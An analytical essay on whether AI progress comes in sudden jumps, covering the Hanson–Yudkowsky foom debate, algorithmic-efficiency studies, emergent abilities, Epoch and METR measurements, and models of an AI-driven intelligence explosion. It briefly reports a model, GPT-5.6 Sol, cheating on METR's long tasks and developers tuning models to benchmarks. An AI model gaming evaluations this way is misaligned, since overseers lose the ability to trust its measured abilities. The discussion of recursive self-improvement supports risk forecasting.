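DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, surprised many people in March 2016 when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, though forecasters on two public prediction sites had put AlphaGo's chances at about 65% just before the match. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Within three days it was good enough to win 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

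DeepMind's own Elo ratings were 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional in 2015, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, 4,858 for a version from early 2017, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's gain of 327 points was the smallest of the three increases, and was less remarkable than the way it learned.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's theory did not allow for a program that learned as AlphaGo Zero did. On that theory, one laboratory should not get far ahead, because applying AI to any field takes many components developed by firms across the market. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler. If others could not build one, Yudkowsky wrote, it was because Google had special chips, DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both. He had based most of his case for foom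 on self-improvement, and AlphaGo Zero made a very fast gain without any.

Hanson had already answered a similar claim about earlier Go programs. In *How different AGI software*, he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make one innovation that greatly matters to a product, but he thought most innovation came from detailed practice. After AlphaGo Zero, he added that he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly without much human knowledge. He argued that one capable system with a simple design could not show how complicated a broadly capable system would have to be.

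His main reply was the comparison with earthquakes, in which a single large event hardly changes the estimated distribution. Suppose that 1% of notable advances are very large in a smooth field and 3% are in a lumpy one. If an advance picked at random turns out to be very large, the odds that the field is lumpy triple. But people discussed AlphaGo Zero because it stood out among hundreds of advances. After 300 advances, the chance of at least one very large one is 95% in the smooth field and almost 100% in the lumpy one, so learning that one has happened barely changes the odds. If the next advance is also very large, that is better evidence that the field is lumpy, because nobody selected it for its size.

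The reply would fail if an advance were so big that a smooth field would almost never produce it, but a gain of 327 points on top of one of 1,119 was not that big. Big advances also continued after Go. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a huge amount of computing power beat many specialised programs. These advances begin to look like the series of large lumps that Hanson said would be stronger evidence.

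The computing power used to train AlphaGo Zero complicates Yudkowsky's reading, however. The program needed only four of Google's chips to play, but its three days of training required far more. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that training it took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet had five years earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small team could pull ahead through insight alone. DeepMind's lead was also brief. In May 2018, Facebook released an open-source program based on the same method, and it won all 14 of its games against leading professionals.

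### How much computing power do better methods save?

Researchers usually compare advances in algorithms by how much computation each one saves. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a twofold gain. They estimate these gains by fitting a statistical model to many published systems or by training old and new designs side by side.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the statistical approach. They analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and began from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors:

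loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods multiply the effective values of N and D by a factor that grows exponentially over time, so a model from 2020 would perform like a larger one from 2015. They calculated from the fitted growth rates that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

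Continued from 2014 to 2023, this pace gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold. The transformer accounted for about 7-fold, with a range of 3 to 46. Because the gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. On this estimate, the transformer contributed about 20% of the total (log 7 / log 22,000), or nearly two years of progress at this pace.

This result gives Hanson only weak support, because the method assumes smooth exponential progress and so could not have revealed much lumpiness. When Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace had changed at various dates, they found a pronounced difference only around the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and their data were too sparse to rule out smaller ones.

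In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how much more or less computing power each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the computing power needed by less than half. Combining all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain, a tiny part of the estimated 22,000-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

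They found most of the missing gains by comparing designs at different sizes. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. Both designs improve with more computing power, but the transformer improves faster, so its advantage grows with model size. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, and they estimated that it was 77 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2017.

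The saving grows because a transformer's avoidable loss falls faster with computing power than an LSTM's. If the LSTM's loss falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is computing power, and the transformer's in proportion to C^(−a), the saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/a). For example, if b is 80% of a, every tenfold rise in computing power multiplies the saving by about 1.6, without any further invention.

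Another change also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra computing power on bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that developers should increase model size and training data equally. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the budget that the trend among notable models gives for 2023. The very largest models used far more. At that budget, the gains divide as follows:

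| Change | Saving in computing power | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The 352-fold figure is the weakest. The LSTMs in the experiments had at most about 20 million parameters, and extending the curve that far turns a small error in the measured slope into a large one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, whose own estimate is in question, says an earlier version of the work extrapolated heroically across five powers of ten. He still thinks it strongly supports the idea that a few changes, combined with growing budgets, produced much of the measured progress. He also accepts a criticism that his own estimate of the pace may be up to nine times too fast.

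### Does AI still advance by many small steps?

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, most of the progress in language-model algorithms up to 2023 came from one advance. This counts strongly against the claim that most of the value lies in many small innovations. Gundlach and colleagues describe the pattern as long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

Whether the transformer also counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend it is compared with. At Ho's pace, with the compute needed halving about every eight months, a 77-fold cut in 2017 equals between four and five years of progress, well below the ten-year threshold. But the transformer itself accounts for much of that pace. The other changes in the table together cut compute only about tenfold in eleven years, and at that rate a 77-fold cut would have taken about 21 years. The 21-year figure is probably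 too high, since the experiments did not cover better data or the earlier development of the LSTM.

The transformer's savings also grew gradually, over several years, as developers trained larger models, so a single large idea produced a fairly smooth rise in performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the available computing power limits how much better algorithms can help. In that case, a leap in algorithms cannot bring an equal leap in ability until developers have enough computing power to exploit it.

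This is reassuring about sudden jumps but less so about early warning. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look ordinary in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some might even do worse at first. Large developers also gain more from such methods than small ones do. At the smallest budgets in the comparison, total algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. A lumpy advance of this kind favours whoever already has the most computing power, unlike the small team in Hanson's description of foom.

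AI progress also came from computing power, and the amount that developers used to train models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. If that growth is added to the gains from better algorithms, the transformer accounts for about 8% of the total on Ho's figures and about 27% on Gundlach's. Both shares may be too low, because the transformer also made it practical to use so much computing power.

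Data also improved, apparently in smaller steps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a publicly available training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text reduced the computing power needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest lump, the introduction of the transformer.

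Much of the gain from data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. This fits Hanson's picture of detailed practice rather well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. But Patel and Han worked at a very small scale, where careful filtering may matter more than for the largest models. They also suspect that better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which their test could not show.

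How lumpy AI progress looks therefore depends on the period examined. One design change may outweigh all the others from 2012 to 2023, but progress within that design from 2019 onwards looks much more like an accumulation of small improvements.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model's abilities might change abruptly even if the inputs grow smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the dozens of examples they collected, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

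Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the correct option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the same models improved smoothly.

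The effect is the same as in the 100-step job described earlier, which a single mistake could ruin. With ten independent steps, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that the whole task is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model goes from an average of 8 correct steps to 9.5 on a ten-step task, the improvement in steps is modest, but the share of tasks it finishes rises more than fivefold. At 50% accuracy per step, a test of 100 attempts would probably record no successes, and the tester might conclude that the model lacked the ability entirely.

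The rise in the last column could take years. Suppose the error rate per step halves whenever computing power grows tenfold. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% then takes a hundredfold increase. The computing power used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so this would take a little over three years without better methods. The rise would look sudden mainly to someone who tested models rarely or compared only a few sizes.

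Scoring does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even under smoother scoring. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation. They trained the same small model repeatedly from different random starting points, and on some tasks each copy tended either to learn the skill or to miss it. Larger models were more likely to learn it, so the odds could rise smoothly with size while any one series of models appeared to jump.

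Real tasks also violate the assumption that steps are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in their context, which makes long tasks harder than the simple formula predicts. Models that reason before answering were much less affected. A change that stops errors from causing more errors could therefore greatly improve performance on long tasks while hardly affecting short ones.

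Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism is a strong point about prediction but a much weaker reason not to worry, because people often care only about whether AI can complete the whole task. If the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, the defenders may notice nothing until the attack works.

How sharp the change feels also depends on whether users can tolerate failure. If each attempt has an 11% chance of working, an attacker who needs only one success in 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of getting it. The same system would be useless to a hospital that must get each case right the first time. Dangerous uses that allow many attempts may therefore become practical well before the valuable uses that would draw attention to the ability.

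### How the predictions of 2008 fared

In their 2008 debate and later exchanges up to 2013, Hanson and Yudkowsky made several predictions that we can now check, at least roughly.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will brain emulations come before other human-level AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
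| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Yes | Improvements will mostly stay local | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Yes | A good design can skip much of it | Disputed |
| Will a few insights be enough? | No, thousands | Perhaps ten, or even one or two | Disputed |

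The evidence favours Hanson most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes AlexNet quite well.

He was also right that designs would become more alike. Most leading systems now use some form of transformer, and an improvement to the transformer can help with text, images and speech. But Yudkowsky was partly right to expect that AIs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned. Developers still cannot simply merge the knowledge of two language models trained separately. They can train one on the other's output, but they often start again from scratch.

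The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge has shifted back and forth. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, a messier problem than Go, began by imitating human players. Language models then absorbed a large part of what people had written, as Hanson's view would suggest. According to Patel and Han, many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This depends less on human examples, although the model still begins with what it learned from human text.

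Both sides can also find support in the role that insights have played. The transformer is a simple idea with enormous effects, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it needed a vast increase in computing power and a lot of patient engineering, as Hanson would expect. Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was, because such simple designs do so many different things. Critics reply that he did not clearly predict this in 2008. He had mainly predicted that human-level AI would be able to work across many fields, which is a claim about its breadth and not about the simplicity of its design.

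The central dispute is whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself, and it remains unresolved. But Yudkowsky has changed his view of what might come first. He had thought rapid gains would require recursive self-improvement, and he was unpleasantly surprised by how far systems could get with more computing power alone. He now finds it more plausible that AI will spend some time at interesting levels of ability, perhaps above human level, before anything like foom begins.

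## Has the AI frontier jumped since 2023?

Chess ratings and image contests each measure one narrow skill. Testing whether AI as a whole has jumped requires a measure that covers many skills over several years, and the Epoch Capabilities Index probably comes closest. Epoch AI builds it by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a method that assumes nothing about how abilities change over time, so it shouldn't turn a jump into a smooth line.

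### The reasoning models of late 2024

In an earlier edition of the index, the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It raised the highest score by 5.9 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.8 years rather than twelve weeks, so o1-preview was about a year and a half ahead of trend.

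Epoch AI revises old scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so the size of the jump changes too. In its September 2026 table, o1-mini scores slightly higher than o1-preview, a larger model released the same day. In November 2026 Epoch adopted a new statistical method, which put GPT-4 at 122, according to Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch's data. The last row below assumes that the new method left o1-mini's score unchanged.

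| Edition and model | GPT-4's score | Old rate, points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier edition, o1-preview | 125.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| September 2026, o1-preview | 126.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| September 2026, o1-mini | 126.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| November 2026, o1-mini | 122 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

All four figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. But they depend heavily on GPT-4's score, which is quite uncertain. Epoch's September table gives it a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that range, o1-mini was only about eight months ahead of trend. If it was 129.2, the record had hardly risen before September 2024, and the same gain by o1-mini would be a ten-year discontinuity.

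GPT-4 is also a poor starting point for a trend because it was so far ahead of its time. It scored 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released three months later. No model beat it for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored just 0.3 points higher. Extrapolating from that flat year would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten years ahead of the trend, though few people remember it as a revolution. AI Impacts would not call that jump robust, because a trend drawn from two data points is unreliable.

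Another measure of the o1 jump is how long models without the new method took to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 137.6 in February 2025, a point more than o1-mini. So the older approach took five and a half months to reach the same level. This may understate the jump a little, because developers could by then learn from the reasoning models, but it suggests the estimates near two years are too high.

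### A faster trend afterwards

In December 2024 the full version of o1 added another six points. AI Impacts usually started a new trend line after two surprising jumps in a row, and that seems right here. Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning improved by 6. Against this new trend, o1 was only about two months early.

Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and on those three the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a 40% acceleration in another measure to October. Few models set records in that period, so the exact date is uncertain, but reasoning models may have added to a speed-up that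 had already begun.

Progress on the index has still been somewhat lumpy. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, developers broke the record 17 times and raised it by 36 points. Two of those steps, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 35% of the gain. Both models applied the same idea, and most of the later record-setters built on it. No other step added more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate.

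### What would a ten-year jump look like?

The ten-year threshold made sense for ships and bridges, but AI may be improving too fast for it to be useful. The time horizon, which measures ability in more familiar units, helps show why. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimated how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. For OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, this was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

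When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the 129-day doubling time Globaia gives for METR's data since 2023. So a year of progress now makes the horizon about seven times longer.

A ten-year discontinuity on this trend would require an immediate gain of 140 points. The record rose by only about 52 points between GPT-4 and November 2026. A 140-point gain is 28 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person 30,000 years of nonstop work. No real system could meet that threshold, so the absence of a ten-year jump in recent AI is almost no evidence about whether dangerous jumps are possible.

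A one-year jump would be too small to register on AI Impacts' scale. Yet it could take AI from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take seven, and a company or government that had planned for one-day tasks might be quite unprepared for the longer ones.

Counting in years is still useful for safety work because it shows how much preparation time is lost. If researchers expect to have three years to prepare for a certain kind of system and it arrives a year and a half early, they lose half their time, regardless of how much the system's abilities grew. By this measure, the o1 jump was modest but not trivial. The faster trend that followed takes away more of that time, because at 14 points a year instead of 3, abilities that seemed a decade away arrive in a little over two years.

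### Narrow tests leap while the index climbs

Single benchmarks often move much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the foundation's like-for-like scoring. The same model made a much smaller gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where OpenAI reported a score of 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

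Some of this abruptness comes from the shape of the scoring curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models a benchmark score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same family, α is 0.21, and going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points, or 11 months at the current rate. For another benchmark, WeirdML, α is 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points, or two and a half years. So even if general ability improved steadily, scores would appear to jump on ARC-AGI and rise slowly on WeirdML.

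The curve doesn't fully explain the jump on ARC-AGI-3. If that test had the same slope as the earlier one, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would have taken about 28 points, or two years, of general progress. It took less than six months. Either the newer test has a far steeper curve or developers found something that helps specifically with this kind of puzzle. Scores close to zero are also a poor guide to ability, so ability at the start may have been higher than it looked.

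One company's best score can jump much more than the best score by any company. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, Anthropic's models went from under 10% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% with Claude Fable 5 in roughly half a year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so most of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

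Other abilities lag far behind. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complicated board game, on which models struggled to learn from their own experience.

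This fits Hanson's claim that jumps in narrow fields average out over wider ones. But the index leaves out much of mental work. It covers only what benchmark designers choose to test and can score automatically or cheaply, and developers can train their models to do well on those tests. A broad jump in managing people, for example, might barely change the index.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

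The strongest candidate for a sudden jump since o1 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It alarmed many people because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. According to hugobowne's notes page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. Some people who studied the results concluded that the company had made six months or more of progress in two months, which would put Mythos Preview at least four months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. But with only one or two models after the slope changes, it is hard to tell from such a fit whether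 progress jumped once or sped up lastingly.

Epoch's public records look less dramatic. Mythos Preview is not among the record-setters in Epoch's September table. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released later in April, raised the record by 3.2 points, and Claude Fable 5 added 0.8 in June. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the two indexes disagree because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd thinks Anthropic's index is more important to watch, because coding skills could help AI speed up its own development.

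METR's time horizon could have settled the matter, but Mythos Preview was too capable for the test. METR estimated the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but they still made up only 31 of the 228 tasks.

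The lower bound for Mythos Preview is roughly on trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. At a doubling every 129 days, that would grow to a little under 17 hours in two months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the model was about four months ahead of trend, and if it was 64 hours, about eight months. METR's error bars are about a factor of two in each direction, so a four-month jump would be hard to detect.

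METR's treatment of cheating can matter more than any of this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The difference is over four and a half doublings, or about 1.6 years of progress, as large as most estimates of the o1 jump. Statistical choices have smaller effects. METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

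The clearest evidence for a jump comes from hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of a hacking exercise, though earlier models had completed parts of it. In May 2026, the Institute also reported that the newest models were above its earlier trend on cyber tasks.

Being the first model to finish a task can look like a larger advance than it is, as with the ten-step tasks described earlier. If the first failure ends an attempt, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 15 of the 32 steps on average and finishes 19% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 23 and finishes 52% of the time. But Mythos Preview seems to have had effects outside the laboratory too, since Epoch noticed a spike in publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities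 after it appeared.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump is stronger for practical hacking than for general ability. Its general ability may have been several months ahead of trend, but there is no good reason to believe it was several years ahead. Even in hacking, anyone who had been counting the steps completed by earlier models would have had some warning.

### What has happened since October 2026?

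In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, including some unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On Anthropic's version of the index, the rate rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

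In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress otherwise didn't change. He had always doubted this, and he thinks the unreleased internal models rule it out, because scores kept rising quickly after the supposed jump.

Even a doubled pace produces only a moderate lead in the first year. After twelve months at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. That lead is smaller than most estimates for o1, but it came through a series of models and would keep growing for as long as the faster pace lasted.

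Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In August 2025 its best model was more than five points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Its best score rose by 18 points over that period while the overall record rose by 12.5, so Anthropic was improving about 1.4 times as fast as the frontier. METR also got 1.4 when it added other companies' models to its trend. METR thinks this lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks.

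The public frontier shows much less of a change. Epoch still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its revised index puts Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, at 174. The record therefore rose by about 18 points a year between the first two models and about 19 a year between the last two. The earlier period is a demanding comparison because it includes the o1 jump. Globaia describes the November rise as a jump too and leaves open whether it will prove a one-off. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5 had in June, five months earlier. That would put it about five months ahead of a trend of 14 points a year, though the two scores are only roughly comparable because of the revision.

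These models are also not yet substitutes for staff, despite their high scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's assessment. METR's researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence before publication. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Scheme notes that the public figures fit two different explanations. A one-time change, such as a bigger training run, may have moved Anthropic to a new, steady pace. Or each improvement in its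 models may be helping to produce the next one sooner, in which case the pace will keep rising.

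## Could AI that does AI research produce a jump without precedent?

People did the research behind every jump in the historical record, including the Great Eastern and the atomic bomb, so later progress still depended on how many people worked on the next problem. If AI systems take over AI research, each advance will also increase the research labor available for the next one. This is the strongest reason to distrust a comparison between AI and ships, bridges and explosives.

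Earlier technologies also helped with research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that writing, printing and digital networks let people keep and share what they had learned, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may differ in how much of the research it does. A faster chip speeds up only the part of chip design that runs on computers, while AI could eventually do all of AI research.

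Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a commercial interest in the subject. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Unlike foom, this could happen at several companies at once.

### How the feedback loop works

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. Its most important number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency, A, measures how much AI ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far.

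Suppose AI supplies all the effort and the amount of computing power stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to A. It follows that

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, growth slows down. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

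At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the developer now has twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 2.8 and the third takes 2. An endless series of these doublings would take just under 14 months. Software can't improve without end, so progress would have to hit some limit before then.

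At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before (4, 8 and then 16 months). *The AI explosion might never happen* calls this a "software fizzle".

The table shows how long it would take for progress to become ten times as fast if the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
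|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Never | – |
| 1 | 1 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 33 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12 | 100-fold |

If r is only slightly above 1, software has to improve enormously before the pace changes much, and it may reach its limits first. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden therefore include the distance to those limits in their model, as well as r and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. They describe the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

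That initial speed-up could be large. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Many of the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work, so the gain in research output would be smaller than the increase in headcount.

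Progress can therefore surge at first even if it later fizzles. Suppose r is 0.5, efficiency has been doubling every eight months, and automation multiplies effective research effort by 100 overnight. The next doubling takes about two and a half days, and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before. Progress returns to its old pace after about eight months, but by then efficiency has risen 100-fold, which would previously have taken almost four and a half years. In practice, companies are automating their research step by step, which would spread the surge over a longer period.

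Even the explosive case would hardly register on AI Impacts' scale. At r = 2, the first five doublings take about 11 months and the next five take two months. After ten doublings, software is 1,000 times as efficient, but only a little over two years ahead of a trend of doubling every four months. To reach the ten-year threshold, software would have to become about ten billion times as efficient.

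Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, and software is only one of them. Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can use a better AI for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### How high are the returns to research?

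In fields from agriculture to computer chips, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. That alone does not show that r is below 1, because in this model steady growth always takes growing effort, as researchers solve the easier problems first. The loop accelerates if AI's improvements add researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, so a fully automated loop could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2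 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues use a lower value of r in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume efficiency and research effort both triple each year, basing the figure for effort on the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, which have each grown about that fast. Their r is therefore 1, exactly on the boundary.

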